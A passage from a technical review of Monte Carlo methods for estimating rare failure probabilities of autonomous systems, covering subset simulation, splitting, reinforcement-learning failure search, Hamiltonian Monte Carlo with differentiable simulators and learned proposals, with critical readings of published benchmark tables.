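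In *Branching Subset Simulation*, Kinnear and DiazDelaO (2022) ran subset simulation 100 times with these settings, and 77 runs missed the main failure region. The number was higher than 62 probably because the samples were correlated. Hardly any run gave an estimate close to the true value. The runs that missed the region gave estimates about 100 times too low. The average over all 100 runs was 2.4 × 10⁻⁵, which implies that the other 23 averaged about 10⁻⁴, three times the true value.

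*Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (Kanjilal and Bect, 2026) repeated the example 10,000 times at each of four sample sizes, keeping a fifth of the runs at each level. The last column below shows what the direct Monte Carlo formula gives for the same number of simulations.

| Samples per level | Average simulations | Relative error, subset simulation | Relative error, direct Monte Carlo |
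|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 2,386 | 4.07 | 3.62 |
| 500 | 4,527 | 2.90 | 2.63 |
| 1,000 | 8,428 | 1.92 | 1.93 |
| 4,000 | 29,347 | 0.92 | 1.03 |

Subset simulation has no real advantage over direct Monte Carlo here, and its errors are harder to notice. Direct Monte Carlo with 4,527 runs usually finds no failures, so the tester knows that more runs are needed. Subset simulation usually finds plenty of failures and gives a believable probability that is far too low.

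Kanjilal and Bect propose dividing the input space into wedges that start at the origin and giving each wedge its own thresholds. With 500 samples per level, ordinary subset simulation is typically wrong by a factor of 78. Using two wedges separated by a diagonal line, with one kind of failure in each, reduces the error to a factor of about 3. If the line is vertical instead, the error is still a factor of 76, because the right-hand wedge contains nearly all the x1 failures and half of the x2 failures, so the samples there still move towards large x2. To choose the wedges well, the tester needs a new kind of domain knowledge, namely roughly where the failures are.

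In another of Breitung's examples, a run fails if x1 exceeds 5 or x2 falls below −4. With the smaller of 5 − x1 and 4 + x2 as the score, subset simulation gives roughly the correct probability, 3.17 × 10⁻⁵. Breitung then replaces 4 + x2 with an S-shaped curve that reaches zero at the same point but is almost flat among ordinary runs. The same runs fail, but the estimate drops to 2.87 × 10⁻⁷. The printed curve never exceeds 0.5, so it would be the smaller term for nearly every run and lead to the right failures. The drop appears if the curve is ten times as high, so the formula probably lacks a scale factor. Yang, Cao and colleagues, in *Robustness of Subset Simulation to Functional Forms of Limit State Functions*, also study how the estimate depends on the form of the score, using linear, exponential and scaled scores.

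Breitung also tested a score with four equally likely failure regions. Only 9 of 50 executions found all four, while 29 found three, 11 found two and one found a single region. He warns that missing regions could bias the estimated failure probability downwards. This needn't happen when the regions are perfectly symmetric, because the same fraction of runs passes each threshold in every region. But the tester would still miss some of the ways the system fails.

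He concludes that engineers should use subset simulation only where a separate method can verify the result. That restriction is severe given that the examples are small problems designed to break the algorithm. The weakness also isn't specific to Markov chains. Kinnear and DiazDelaO (2026), in *Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation*, describe it in a broader class of methods that includes the cross-entropy method, and compare these methods to optimisers that get stuck in local optima. A tester who replaces MCMC with another method guided by the same score may therefore still miss the main failures.

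### Temporal logic on a car and a landing plane

Breitung's scores are the smaller of two margins, as are STL's scores for a requirement that joins two conditions with "and". Scher and colleagues used MCMC to estimate the probability that a robot violates such a requirement. They combined elliptical slice sampling, described earlier, with splitting, and set each level so that about half of the samples pass it.

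They say that the method has no tuning parameters and requires no domain knowledge, but it assumes a known noise distribution and a score that is *Lipschitz continuous*, meaning that it can't change faster than some fixed rate M. One version of their sampler uses M to run fewer simulations. Suppose it simulates a point on the ellipse whose score is 0.4 above the threshold. If the score can change by at most 2 per radian, no point within 0.2 radians can score below the threshold, so the sampler removes that stretch and draws the next point from what remains.

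The tester has to supply an initial value for M. The sampler raises M only after ruling out the entire ellipse, so if M is somewhat too low, the sampler can remove stretches that contain failures without raising M.

Scher and colleagues first tried the two-corner problem and report accuracy comparable to Sinha and colleagues' for the same number of simulations. They then chose systems that fail often enough to check the results with direct Monte Carlo.

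One system was a simulated car merging into traffic, steered by a neural network that took in 240 laser distance readings at each of 200 steps. The car had to collect a driving reward of at least 207 and avoid spending more than five consecutive steps below 18 metres per second. The other system was a small plane that had to perch on a wire. The researchers varied either its starting position or the noise on its one control surface.

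| Test | Random inputs | MCMC simulations | MCMC estimate | Direct Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, laser noise | 48,000 | 13,449 | 0.5% | 0.4 ± 0.05% |
| Plane, starting position | 2 | 8,880 | 0.85% | 0.60 ± 0.08% |
| Plane, control noise | 67 | 18,189 | 0.026% | 0.13 ± 0.02% |

The car result is the most impressive, with reasonable agreement despite 48,000 inputs. The sampled failures formed three groups, in which the car missed the reward target, slowed down too much, or did both. But the failure probability was 0.5%, high enough for direct Monte Carlo to be accurate with the same number of simulations, so this test doesn't show that the method can handle rare failures in 48,000 dimensions.

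With control noise on the plane, the MCMC estimate was five times too low. Random error is an unlikely explanation, because even 100 independent samples at each of a dozen levels would give a relative error of only about 35%. All the sampled failures had a negative push at 0.21 seconds, which is consistent with the sampler having found only one of several failure modes, but Scher and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. Their formula for the maximum error wouldn't have revealed it, because the formula covers only overestimates, assumes independent samples and applies to linear systems.

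The method may not work for chaotic systems or for abrupt, isolated failures. A tester would have to know something about the system to recognise these cases beforehand.

### Moves and thresholds that tune themselves

A tester who knows the system can design better proposals. In the two-corner example, the tester could add a move that reverses the sign of x1. The mirror image of a failure is an equally likely failure, so the chain accepts every such move and visits both corners equally often. For a pendulum with a symmetric controller, the corresponding move reverses all the torques. If the controller turns out not to be symmetric, the chain rejects the mirrored runs that are safe, which wastes simulations but doesn't bias the samples.

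The chain doesn't require this kind of insight, because the autoregressive move works for any system with Gaussian inputs. The tester only has to choose the step size. The adaptive version by Papaioannou and colleagues sets it automatically, but doesn't get the chain across a wide gap between failure regions.

The tester can pay even less attention to the thresholds, because adaptive splitting and its tilted version both set them from the current runs. The tester still chooses the number of runs per level and the share to keep. In Breitung's first example, raising the number of runs per level from 250 to 4,000 reduces the error more than fourfold, but the output of a single execution gives no sign that more runs are needed.

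Even when the step size and thresholds are set automatically, the tester still has to provide the disturbance distribution, the robustness function and, for a single chain restricted to failures, a first failing run. According to Kinnear and DiazDelaO, testers of black-box systems usually lack expert information such as a known failing region.

### Training an agent to find the first failure

Lipkis and Agogino use reinforcement learning to find the first failing run. Other testers have used particle-swarm optimisation for the same purpose on the lunar lander. Lipkis and Agogino argue that MCMC is poorly suited to discovering failures because the failure distribution has large flat areas and sudden jumps. A chain that starts far from the likely failures may never converge.

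Their agent controls the disturbances and tries to make the system fail. At each step, it receives a reward with three parts:

- the log probability of the disturbance, which favours likely failures
- a term proportional to how much closer the system has moved to failure
- a bonus for reaching failure

In the first test, a drone with no working altitude control flies for five steps while random gusts change its height. It fails if it drops 15 metres. The exact probability of failure is 9.85 × 10⁻¹², so direct Monte Carlo would need about 10¹¹ runs to see one failure. The agent trained for 100,000 episodes, and the chains then used 10 million simulations. Lipkis and Agogino estimated the probability by *path sampling*, which runs chains at many random tilts between p(x) and the failure distribution and adds up the changes in the logarithm of the normalising constant. Their estimate was 8.6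 × 10⁻¹², with a standard error equivalent to a factor of about 1.8.

The result is accurate, but the problem is easy for MCMC because it has only five inputs and failure depends only on their sum. According to Cérou and Guyader's formula, multilevel splitting with independent samples would reach the same error with about 300 runs at each of 11 levels, without needing a known failure to start from. At ten MCMC steps per run per level, as in the earlier examples, that is about 33,000 simulations. If correlation between the samples quadrupled the variance, 1,200 runs per level would still be enough, or about 130,000 simulations at the same ten steps.

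Over 1,000 repetitions, the estimates were too high by about 0.7 standard errors on average. Lipkis and Agogino leave this bias for further study, but burn-in may be part of the reason. Their algorithm starts every chain from the most likely failure, even when the chain's tilted distribution consists almost entirely of safe runs. The early samples in those chains are then too close to failure, which pushes the estimate up. An ordinary run would be a better starting point for them, and the tester can get one without training an agent.

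The second test had a more realistic fault. A multirotor had to hover inside a square while random noise pushed it around. Its controller was meant to ignore only small displacements from the centre, but a sign error made it ignore any position near the square's diagonals. The vehicle could therefore drift along a narrow diagonal strip to a corner without correction.

The agent learned to exploit these strips in about 10,000 trials. Lipkis and Agogino then ran the chain for 10 million trials and obtained a large set of failures. An equal number of direct Monte Carlo runs produced none, which suggests a failure probability below about 3 × 10⁻⁷. They don't report an estimate of the probability for this test, or an independent set of failures to compare with the samples. They note that the samples still showed some of the asymmetry in the agent's failures. By symmetry, each of the four diagonal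 directions should contain a quarter of the failures, so the chain had not yet corrected the proportions.

The agent replaced some expert knowledge here, because nobody had to tell it about the faulty strips. It needed only a measure of how far the vehicle was from failure. The distance to the edge of the square would be a natural choice. The tester also had to choose the size of the bonus, the weight of the distance term and, for path sampling, a constant that scales the distance.

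A poor distance measure can mislead the agent much as it misleads splitting. In theory, the distance term doesn't change which failure earns the highest total reward, but an agent with limited training may converge on a failure that is easy to reach and never find the more likely one. With this method, the tester doesn't need to know where the failures are, but still needs a good measure of distance to failure.

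## What a differentiable simulator adds

A good measure of distance to failure lets a sampler compare two runs, but the sampler still has to try random changes until one brings a run closer to failure. If the simulator is differentiable, a single computation gives the *gradient* of robustness, a list of d numbers that show how fast r(x) changes with each disturbance. For a pendulum that leans to the right, the gradient would show how much an extra push to the right at each time step would lower the robustness.

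### One move of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) treats the disturbance trajectory as the position of a ball on a landscape. The height of the landscape is U(x) = −log g(x), where g is the density that the chain should sample, so likely trajectories lie in the valleys. One move has four steps:

1. Draw a random momentum v, with one standard normal number for each input.
2. Take L *leapfrog steps* of length h. Each one subtracts (h/2)∇U(x) from the momentum, adds hv to the position, and then subtracts (h/2)∇U from the momentum again, using the gradient at the new position.
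3. Compute the total energy H = U(x) + |v|²/2 at the start and at the end.
4. Move to the end position with probability min(1, exp(H_start − H_end)), and otherwise stay.

If the leapfrog steps were exact, the energy would stay constant and the chain would accept every move. *Posterior-based proposals for speeding up Markov chain Monte Carlo* (2019) notes that the acceptance probability approaches one as the steps shrink, but can become very small when a long path uses large steps.

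For example, the simplified pendulum from earlier falls when the scaled sum of its torques, u, reaches 3.75. With an exponential tilt of β = 5, the landscape is U(u) = u²/2 + 5 × max(3.75 − u, 0). Suppose the chain is at an ordinary safe run with u = 1, draws a momentum of 0.5 and uses h = 0.3.

| Leapfrog steps taken | Scaled sum u | Momentum | Total energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 14.38 |
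| 1 | 1.33 | 1.65 | 14.35 |
| 2 | 1.99 | 2.65 | 14.30 |
| 3 | 2.92 | 3.42 | 14.24 |
| 4 | 4.04 | 3.12 | 13.03 |

Four leapfrog steps turn a safe run into a failing one, and the chain accepts the move because the energy has fallen. An autoregressive move with b = 0.3 changes the sum by only about 0.3, so a chain would need at least nine such moves, all in the right direction, to go as far. The energy drops sharply in the last leapfrog step because that step crosses the failure boundary, where the slope of the landscape changes abruptly. The chain would accept the reverse move only 26% of the time.

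Each leapfrog step requires about one new gradient (*HMC*, 2019). *Leveraging generative models to assist Monte Carlo sampling* (2026) describes how the number of leapfrog steps, L, affects the sampler. With L = 1, HMC becomes a variant of the Langevin sampler. Larger values carry the chain further in one direction, but if L is too large, the path turns back towards its start and wastes gradient evaluations. The *no-U-turn sampler* (NUTS) chooses L automatically. Even with long paths, HMC explores one region well but rarely crosses to another, so it can miss separate failure modes.

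Pushing all the samples straight towards lower robustness can squeeze them together, as Sinha and colleagues show with the two-corner example. Robustness there depends only on the smaller of |x1| and x2, so a sample moves along one axis until the two are equal and then follows the diagonal. All the samples end up on two lines. To correct the probabilities for this squeezing, the tester would need second derivatives of the simulator, which take a lot of computation and in this example don't exist on the diagonals. Leapfrog steps need no such correction. Each part of a step shifts the position by an amount that depends only on the momentum, or the momentum by an amount that depends only on the position, and such shifts preserve volume in the combined space of position and momentum.

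### The path from disturbance to robustness

The gradient has to pass through everything that lies between a disturbance and the final score. Suppose the simulator computes the next state as s_(t+1) = F(s_t, a_t, x_t), where the controller chooses the action a_t from an observation o_t of the state. If S_t is the effect on the state at time t of a small change to one earlier disturbance, the chain rule gives

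S_(t+1) = [∂F/∂s + (∂F/∂a)(∂a/∂o)(∂o/∂s)] × S_t.

The simulator supplies ∂F/∂s and ∂F/∂a, the controller supplies ∂a/∂o, and the sensor model supplies ∂o/∂s. The robustness function must also be differentiable. The controller's derivative matters most when the disturbances are sensor errors. All 1,200 random inputs in the F-16 test are errors in observations, so each one affects the aircraft only through the autopilot. If the autopilot had no usable derivative, the gradient would be zero or undefined for every input, even if the flight simulator were differentiable.

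Robustness is often a minimum over time, such as the closest distance between two aircraft. Its gradient then reflects only the moment of closest approach and jumps when a different moment becomes the closest. Dawson and Fan (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to breaking things*, use a smooth version of the minimum instead:

−(1/b) × log(e^(−b m_1) + e^(−b m_2) + … ),

where m_1, m_2 and so on are the margins at each time step and b = 100. This is always below the true minimum, by at most log(T)/b for T time steps. For the 1,000 time steps and distances in metres in one of their tasks, the difference can reach 7 centimetres. A smaller b gives a smoother gradient but a less accurate score.

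### What a gradient costs

A tester can estimate a gradient from a black-box simulator by changing each of the d inputs in turn, but this takes d extra simulations. *Reverse-mode automatic differentiation* computes all d derivatives in one backward pass. It runs the simulation once, stores the intermediate values, and then applies the chain rule step by step from the robustness back to the inputs.

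Dawson, Parashar and Fan (2024), in *RADIUM*, a study of finding and repairing robot failures, timed simulations with and without this backward pass.

| Task | Random inputs | Plain run (seconds) | Run with gradient (seconds) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm grasping an object | 4 | 0.0045 | 0.0049 | 1.1 |
| Ten drones flying in formation | 1,280 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 1.1 |
| Power grid with 57 nodes | 80 | 0.011 | 0.014 | 1.3 |
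| Large multi-robot search | 200 | 0.0046 | 0.011 | 2.3 |
| Car at an intersection | 30 | 2.2 | 6.7 | 3.0 |
| Drone among moving obstacles | 12 | 0.39 | 1.8 | 4.7 |

The ratio depends little on the number of inputs. For the drone formation, changing the inputs one at a time would take 1,281 runs, while automatic differentiation takes as long as 1.1 runs. The slowest gradients in the table are for two tasks that also require differentiating the camera images.

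HMC needs L of these gradients for every move. With L = 8 and each gradient taking 2.3 times as long as a plain run, one move takes as long as about 19 plain runs, so HMC is only worthwhile if its candidates are much better than random ones.

Memory can be a tighter limit than time, because the computer must store the intermediate values from every time step until the backward pass. For a system that uses a camera, these include the images and the internal values of the neural network that processes them. When memory runs short, Dawson and colleagues suggest the *adjoint method*, which solves a second set of equations backwards in time instead of storing the whole calculation.

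### Why the boundary has to be soft

A hard failure indicator is constant on each side of the failure boundary, so its gradient gives the sampler no information about robustness. A gradient-based sampler would propose moves as though the boundary didn't exist, and the chain would reject every proposal that ended among safe runs.

Smoothing makes the gradient of the log target depend on robustness. For a safe run, the Gaussian weight exp(−r²/2ε) described earlier adds a term that points towards failure, equal to −r/ε times the gradient of r. With ε = 0.01, the size of this factor is 50 at r = 0.5 and 5 at r = 0.05. With the exponential tilt, its size is β at any distance from failure, until it drops to zero at the boundary.

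A sharper boundary requires shorter leapfrog steps, so each move needs more gradients. Leapfrog becomes unstable when its step is longer than about 2/√c, where c is the largest curvature of the landscape. If r changes by one unit for each unit of disturbance, Gaussian smoothing has a curvature of about 1/ε. Steps must be shorter than about 0.2 for ε = 0.01 and about 0.02 for ε = 0.0001. The smaller ε follows the true boundary more closely but needs ten times as many gradients to cover the same distance.

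### The pendulum, the crosswalk and the lander

Delecki and colleagues (2023) tested this approach using NUTS with Gaussian smoothing. They wrote each simulation as a probabilistic program, a program whose random choices a general-purpose sampler can control. They compared the approach with direct Monte Carlo and with *Particle Gibbs*, a gradient-free MCMC method that carries a population of runs forward in time, copies the more promising ones and then selects a new trajectory from the population.

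The systems were the pendulum with 50 torques, a car approaching a pedestrian at a crosswalk, and a lunar lander. In the crosswalk test, the random inputs at each time step were four errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian and two accelerations of the pedestrian. The lander had noisy readings of its rotation, sideways speed and altitude, and failed if it touched down faster than 6 metres per second.

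The last column below divides the number of failures by the running time.

| System and method | Samples that fail | Minutes | Failures per second, as printed | Failures per second, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, HMC | 98% | 22 | 8.0 | 7.4 |
| Pendulum, Particle Gibbs | 0.02% | 27 | 0.0011 | 0.0012 |
| Pendulum, direct Monte Carlo | 0.3% | 2 | 1.2 | 0.25 |
| Crosswalk, HMC | 78% | 40 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
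| Crosswalk, Particle Gibbs | 17% | 40 | 0.0065 | 1.4 |
| Crosswalk, direct Monte Carlo | 0.05% | 3 | 0.85 | 0.056 |
| Lander, HMC | 16% | 375 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| Lander, Particle Gibbs | 0.024% | 810 | 0.000033 | 0.00015 |
| Lander, direct Monte Carlo | 0.003% | 13 | 0.17 | 0.0012 |

The table's failure rates for direct Monte Carlo don't match its other columns. On the pendulum, 10,000 runs produced 30 failures in two minutes, which is 0.25 per second, but the table gives 1.2. The table has other errors too. For example, the highest log-likelihood for direct Monte Carlo on the crosswalk is lower than the average.

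The paper reports that HMC finds failures five to ten times faster than the baselines. If its failure rates and running times are correct, the advantage over direct Monte Carlo is larger, about 30-fold on the pendulum and over 100-fold on the crosswalk. The lander figure is unreliable because direct Monte Carlo found only about one failure there.

However, failures sampled by a chain are correlated, so they give less information than the same number of independent failures. A chain that found one failure and never moved again would have a failure rate of 100%. The paper reports no autocorrelations or effective sample sizes. If the pendulum chains produced fewer than one effective sample for every 30 failures, direct Monte Carlo would have been at least as efficient.

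Judging by the log-likelihoods, the pendulum chains also seem to have sampled the two sides in the wrong proportions. Failures from direct Monte Carlo are exact samples from the failure distribution, and their average log-likelihood was −18.4, with a standard error of about 0.5. The HMC failures averaged −24.7, with an average of −28.1 in the positive direction and −17.4 in the negative direction, so about 68% of them were positive. With the same two averages, only about 10% would have to be positive for the overall average to be −18.4.

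One would expect these numbers if seven of the ten chains started on the positive side and stayed there. The controller may well fail differently in each direction, as the paper finds, but the samples don't reliably show how often each kind of failure happens.

Their coverage measure would not reveal this problem. It is based on how close each point on a grid over the space of disturbances lies to a sampled failure. HMC scored far higher than the baselines, partly because it had thousands of failures and they had few. The measure does not account for probability, so a sampler can raise its score by collecting too many unlikely failures.

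The crosswalk samples do show why finding a variety of failures is useful. In the more likely failures, sensor errors made the car misjudge the pedestrian's distance or speed. In others, the pedestrian changed course, and in extreme cases the pedestrian walked into the car after it had stopped. The baselines found only the failures caused by sensor errors. An engineer might reasonably decide that the car was not to blame for some of the other failures.

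The comparison is weak evidence about MCMC without gradients, because Particle Gibbs is the only gradient-free method tested and its pendulum result is puzzling. The paper uses 1,000 particles, and 1,000 independent pendulum runs contain at least one failure about 95% of the time. A method that selects from so many candidates should find failures much more often than once in 5,000 samples, unless the smoothing was too soft to favour them. The low rate may therefore be due more to the set-up than to gradient-free sampling. The study omits the autoregressive move and multilevel splitting, which would have been stronger competitors.

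It also doesn't estimate a failure probability for any system. On the pendulum, HMC ran for 22 minutes to produce failures, while direct Monte Carlo would have estimated the probability with a 10% error after about 33,000 runs, or seven minutes.

Making a simulator differentiable can require changing the system under test, as it did for the lander. Its controller was originally a lookup table, which has no useful derivative, so Delecki and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate the table and tested the network instead. In the most likely failure, small errors first made the lander appear slightly too low to its controller, and then a larger error made it appear too high, so the controller didn't increase thrust in time. The original controller might respond differently. A tester could check by replaying each failure with the lookup table, which takes one ordinary simulation, but this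 wouldn't reveal failures that only the original controller has.

### Neural bridge sampling

Sinha and colleagues estimate failure probabilities using the tilted densities and bridge formula described earlier, together with a gradient-based sampler. The sampler treats the two parts of the landscape separately. For standard normal inputs, the part from p(x) has an exact solution, a rotation that moves the position x to x cos h + v sin h. The part from the tilt changes only the momentum v, adding −(h/2)β∇r before the rotation and again after it whenever the run is safe.

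Without the two changes to the momentum, this is the autoregressive move with b = sin h. The gradient therefore helps only while the run is safe, and the chain moves like a gradient-free sampler while the run is a failure.

The other component, *warping*, deals with awkwardly shaped failure regions. If a region is long, thin and curved, the step size has to suit its narrowest part, so a chain takes a long time to travel the region's length. After each level, the algorithm trains a normalising flow to turn the current samples into a roughly round cloud, and the chain then moves in the warped space. Warping also increases the overlap between neighbouring densities, which makes the bridge estimates more accurate. Training the flow requires no simulations, but the warped bridge estimates require extra ones, so the researchers reduced the MCMC steps per level from ten to eight to keep the total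 number of simulations the same.

They compared four methods on six problems, each with the same number of simulations. The figures are relative mean-square errors over ten trials.

| Problem | Random inputs | Direct Monte Carlo | Splitting | Gradients | Gradients and warping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two corners | 2 | 1.1821 | 0.0162 | 0.0514 | 0.0051 |
| MountainCar | 2 | 0.2410 | 0.5424 | 0.3856 | 0.0945 |
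| Rocket 1 | 100 | 1.1039 | 0.0325 | 0.0129 | 0.0102 |
| Rocket 2 | 100 | 0.0865 | 0.0151 | 0.0323 | 0.0078 |
| Racing car, attention-based driver | 24 | 1.0866 | 1.0211 | 0.9030 | 0.2285 |
| Racing car, world-model driver | 24 | 0.9508 | 0.8177 | 0.7837 | 0.1218 |

Splitting uses no gradients and still beats direct Monte Carlo by a factor of 34 on the first rocket, which has 100 inputs. It loses to direct Monte Carlo on MountainCar, a two-input problem in which a car has to climb a hill. Direct Monte Carlo's score on MountainCar is uncertain because of its sampling, as noted earlier, but splitting clearly did worse on the small problem than on the large one, so the number of inputs is a bad predictor of difficulty in this table.

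Other researchers had proved that the MountainCar controller always earns a reward above 90 when the car starts from rest within a certain stretch of road. Sinha and colleagues gave the car a tiny random starting speed, which the proof didn't cover, and the reward then failed to exceed 90 about 16 times in a million.

Gradients without warping beat splitting on only four of the six problems, and the gains on the racing cars are 12% and 4%. With ten trials, one mean-square error must be nearly four times another before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, even if the estimates are normally distributed. None of the six differences between splitting and gradients is that large. Adding warping reduces the gradient-based method's error by about that factor or more on five of the six problems, so the evidence for warping is much stronger than that for gradients.

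The comparison also ignores the time needed to compute gradients, because it counts a simulator run that returns both the robustness and its gradient as one query. On the first rocket, gradients reduce the error of splitting by a factor of 2.5. If a run with a gradient takes more than 2.5 times as long as a plain run, splitting is better for the same computing time. The experiment also doesn't test warping without gradients, so it can't show whether warping needs them.

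The car-racing simulator had no usable gradients because it draws an image of the track for the driver at every step. The researchers instead fitted a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that draws a smooth surface through known points, to the latest 1,000 simulations and used the slope of that surface as the gradient. These gradients alone did hardly better than splitting, but combined with warping they had less than a quarter of splitting's error.

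That accuracy was enough to distinguish two drivers that looked equally good in ordinary tests, with average rewards of 903 and 899. The attention-based driver was about 2.6 times as likely as the world-model driver to earn a reward below 150. It failed in two distinct ways, while the world-model driver failed in one.

### Finding failures in order to repair them

Dawson and Fan compared gradient-based and gradient-free MCMC more directly, within a method that alternates between sampling failures and improving the design. They ran the method with both a Langevin sampler and a random walk. These samplers differ only in whether they use the gradient, because the Langevin move becomes a random walk when the gradient is zero.

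The larger tasks had many random inputs. In one, drones had to keep in radio contact in an uncertain wind described by 1,280 numbers. In another, robots searched an area for other robots, whose evasive paths had 100 or 200 inputs. A third task, in which a power grid had to cope with line failures, had 20 or 80. The tasks with an F-16 and a robot arm that pushes objects had only five and seven inputs, respectively.

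The Langevin version converged faster on the search and power-grid tasks, and its advantage was larger on the bigger versions of both. The drone results are unclear because the text lists the formation task both as one where the samplers performed similarly and as one where gradients helped.

The abstract reports that gradients cut the number of iterations by up to half, but computing a gradient typically made each run take two to three times as long, so even in the best case the total computing time is roughly the same. Gradients are more worthwhile where they add less time to each run, as in the power grid, where they added about 30% in the later timings. The abstract also reports designs with up to ten times lower cost.

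All these figures measure the repaired design's performance, so they are only indirect evidence about sampling. Dawson and Fan also tested each repaired design on 100,000 random cases. With either sampler, the sampled failures accurately represented the worst of these cases, which the two baseline optimisation methods often missed. This shows that the chains found severe failures, but not that each kind of failure appeared as often as it should. Their target also differs from the failure distribution because it multiplies p(x) by the exponential of the cost, which gives more weight to more severe failures. In the last rounds of some runs, they replaced sampling with plain gradient descent, which improved the designs but does not draw samples from any distribution.

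They also prove that the Langevin sampler needs at most on the order of d² steps. The theorem assumes that the log density of the disturbances curves downwards by at least m far from the centre, that the cost curves by at most L, and that m is greater than L. For standard normal inputs, m is 1 everywhere, so the downward curve outweighs the cost's curvature and the target has a single peak. With these inputs, the theorem therefore doesn't cover systems with several failure modes.

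The full bound also contains a factor of e^(40LR²), where R is the radius of the central region where the density need not curve downwards. If LR² is 1, this factor is about 2 × 10¹⁷. The theorem also doesn't show that samplers with gradients are faster, because it gives no lower bound for samplers without them.

*RADIUM* extends the method to systems with cameras. Dawson and colleagues needed a simulator that was differentiable all the way through the camera image. Existing simulators such as CARLA weren't, so the team wrote its own, along with a basic renderer. They tested the method in six environments with cameras and six without.

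On tasks without cameras, the gradient-based methods produced safer designs than the gradient-free ones. On tasks with cameras, an older method that uses gradients to search for the worst failure did no better than a black-box search. Both versions of RADIUM produced controllers with low failure rates on these tasks, and gradients improved the result on only some of them.

The camera tasks had between 4 and 30 random inputs, so searching for failures didn't require much help from gradients. Gradients could be more useful for repairing the controllers, which had 64,000 to 266,000 adjustable parameters. In a hardware test with a model car, the original controller failed in 5 of 20 trials and the repaired one in 1 of 20. The failure rate also fell in simulation, from 4.4% to 0.6%, but 20 trials per controller are too few to measure the size of the improvement on hardware.

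### Where gradients break down

Automatic differentiation can often return a useless gradient, most simply when the simulator contains a discrete decision. Suppose a car brakes only when its sensor shows a gap of less than 20 metres. If the true gap is 19.9 metres, a sensor error of 0.2 metres stops the car from braking and may cause a crash. Changing the error slightly doesn't change the decision, so the derivative of braking with respect to the error is zero. Automatic differentiation returns that zero without a warning, and the gradient doesn't guide the sampler towards the errors that prevent braking. A lookup table, like the lander's original controller, has the same problem.

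Random inputs can be discrete too. The wind model for the rockets has five random inputs per second, and two of them are coin tosses that help set the direction of the gusts. A sampler can therefore use gradients in the usual way for at most 60 of the 100 inputs.

Contact between solid objects causes a similar problem. A small change in the path of a robot's hand has no effect on a bottle until the hand touches it, and then the effect appears suddenly. Many simulators of contact also solve an optimisation problem at each time step to find the next state. Dawson and colleagues warn that differentiating through the solver's steps usually gives poor gradients. They recommend using the implicit function theorem to get the derivative from the equations that the solution satisfies.

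Camera images are hard to differentiate at the edges of objects. When one object moves in front of another, a pixel switches from one colour to the other, and the gradients that a renderer computes there can vary wildly. Dawson and colleagues blur the scene to soften these jumps, which gives better gradients but makes the images slightly different from what the real camera would produce.

The gradients of long chaotic runs are correct but too large to use. If the effect of a small disturbance doubles every second, it grows about a billion-fold in 30 seconds. The gradient is then accurate only for changes of around a billionth of a unit, so a leapfrog step of normal length leads to a trajectory unrelated to the one the gradient predicts. The chaotic fluid simulation described earlier would have this problem.

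Dawson and Fan acknowledge that they don't know how much discontinuities slow their sampler down in practice. Large jumps could easily make a gradient-based sampler worse than a random walk, since it would spend compute on the gradient and then move in the wrong direction.

### A poor gradient with the right target

Inaccurate gradients need not bias Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. If the leapfrog steps use any other fixed function of position in place of ∇U(x), they still preserve volume, and reversing the momentum still retraces the path. If the chain computes the energies at both ends of the path with the true simulator, the acceptance rule restores the correct balance between moves in each direction, and the chain keeps the same target distribution. A worse gradient only means shorter useful moves or more rejections.

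The table shows the effect on the earlier pendulum move. The start, momentum and step length stay the same, and only the slope that the sampler assumes for the tilt changes. The true slope is 5.

| Assumed slope towards failure | Scaled sum after four steps | Change in true energy | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (correct) | 4.04 | −1.34 | 100% |
| 2 (too weak) | 2.11 | −3.35 | 100% |
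| 0 (tilt ignored) | 0.83 | +0.85 | 43% |
| −5 (wrong direction) | −2.38 | +33.5 | about 3 in 10¹⁵ |

The chain still moves towards failure with the weak slope, but doesn't reach it in one move. With the slope reversed, the sampler proposes a run far from failure, which the chain almost certainly rejects. A chain that used only the reversed slope would have the right target distribution in theory, but would hardly ever move.

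Both studies with difficult gradients rely on this rule. Dawson and colleagues credit the acceptance step for the success of their camera tests, because it rejects the large jumps that bad gradients cause. Sinha and colleagues always compute acceptance with the true density instead of assuming that the flow has learned it perfectly. Radford Neal notes more generally in *MCMC using Hamiltonian dynamics* (2012) that approximate paths can be worth using for many statistical problems.

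Using an approximate gradient can take less computation than using a true one. With a fitted model such as the Gaussian process, all L leapfrog steps can use the model, and the real simulator runs only at the end point. Each move then requires one simulation without gradients instead of L simulations with them.

The fitted model must stay fixed while the chain runs, because a changing gradient breaks the reversibility that the argument depends on. The racing-car experiment largely respects this by refitting the model only after all the chains have finished their steps for a level. The real simulator must also compute the robustness in the acceptance step. Sinha and colleagues mention using a fitted model for some of those evaluations as an option. This saves more simulations, but the chain then samples the failures that the model predicts, which may not be failures of the real system.

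The same approach could have tested the lander's original controller, a lookup table. The neural copy would supply the gradients, and the simulator would run the lookup table to decide whether to accept each move. The chain would then sample failures of the lookup table, and errors in the copy would lower the acceptance rate without changing the target distribution.

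## Learned proposals that need no gradients

A neural network can supply gradients by imitating a controller, or it can generate failing runs directly. In the second case, the tester trains the network on simulator runs until most of the runs it generates are failures, so the simulator does not need to return derivatives. The researchers who consider MCMC feasible only in low dimensions suggest these *learned proposals* instead.

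### One disturbance at a time

A single proposal for all 1,200 inputs of the F-16 test is hard to learn. Even a normal distribution has about 720,000 parameters describing how the inputs vary together. In their paper on state-dependent proposals, Delecki and colleagues avoid this by learning a proposal for one time step instead of a whole trajectory. At each step, two small neural networks take the current state of the simulation and return the mean and covariance of a normal distribution, from which the sampler draws the next disturbance. For the F-16, the networks turn 13 state variables into a distribution over six sensor errors. Together they have fewer than 7,000 parameters, and the same networks are used at all 200 steps.

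Only the disturbances have a new distribution, so the importance weight of a run is a product over its T steps:

w = [p(x_1 | s_1) / q(x_1 | s_1)] × … × [p(x_T | s_T) / q(x_T | s_T)].

In principle, such a proposal can be perfect. Let V(s) be the probability that a run in state s will end in failure, where the state includes the time and whether the run has already failed. If disturbance x leads from s to s′, the best proposal is

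q*(x | s) = p(x | s) × V(s′) / V(s).

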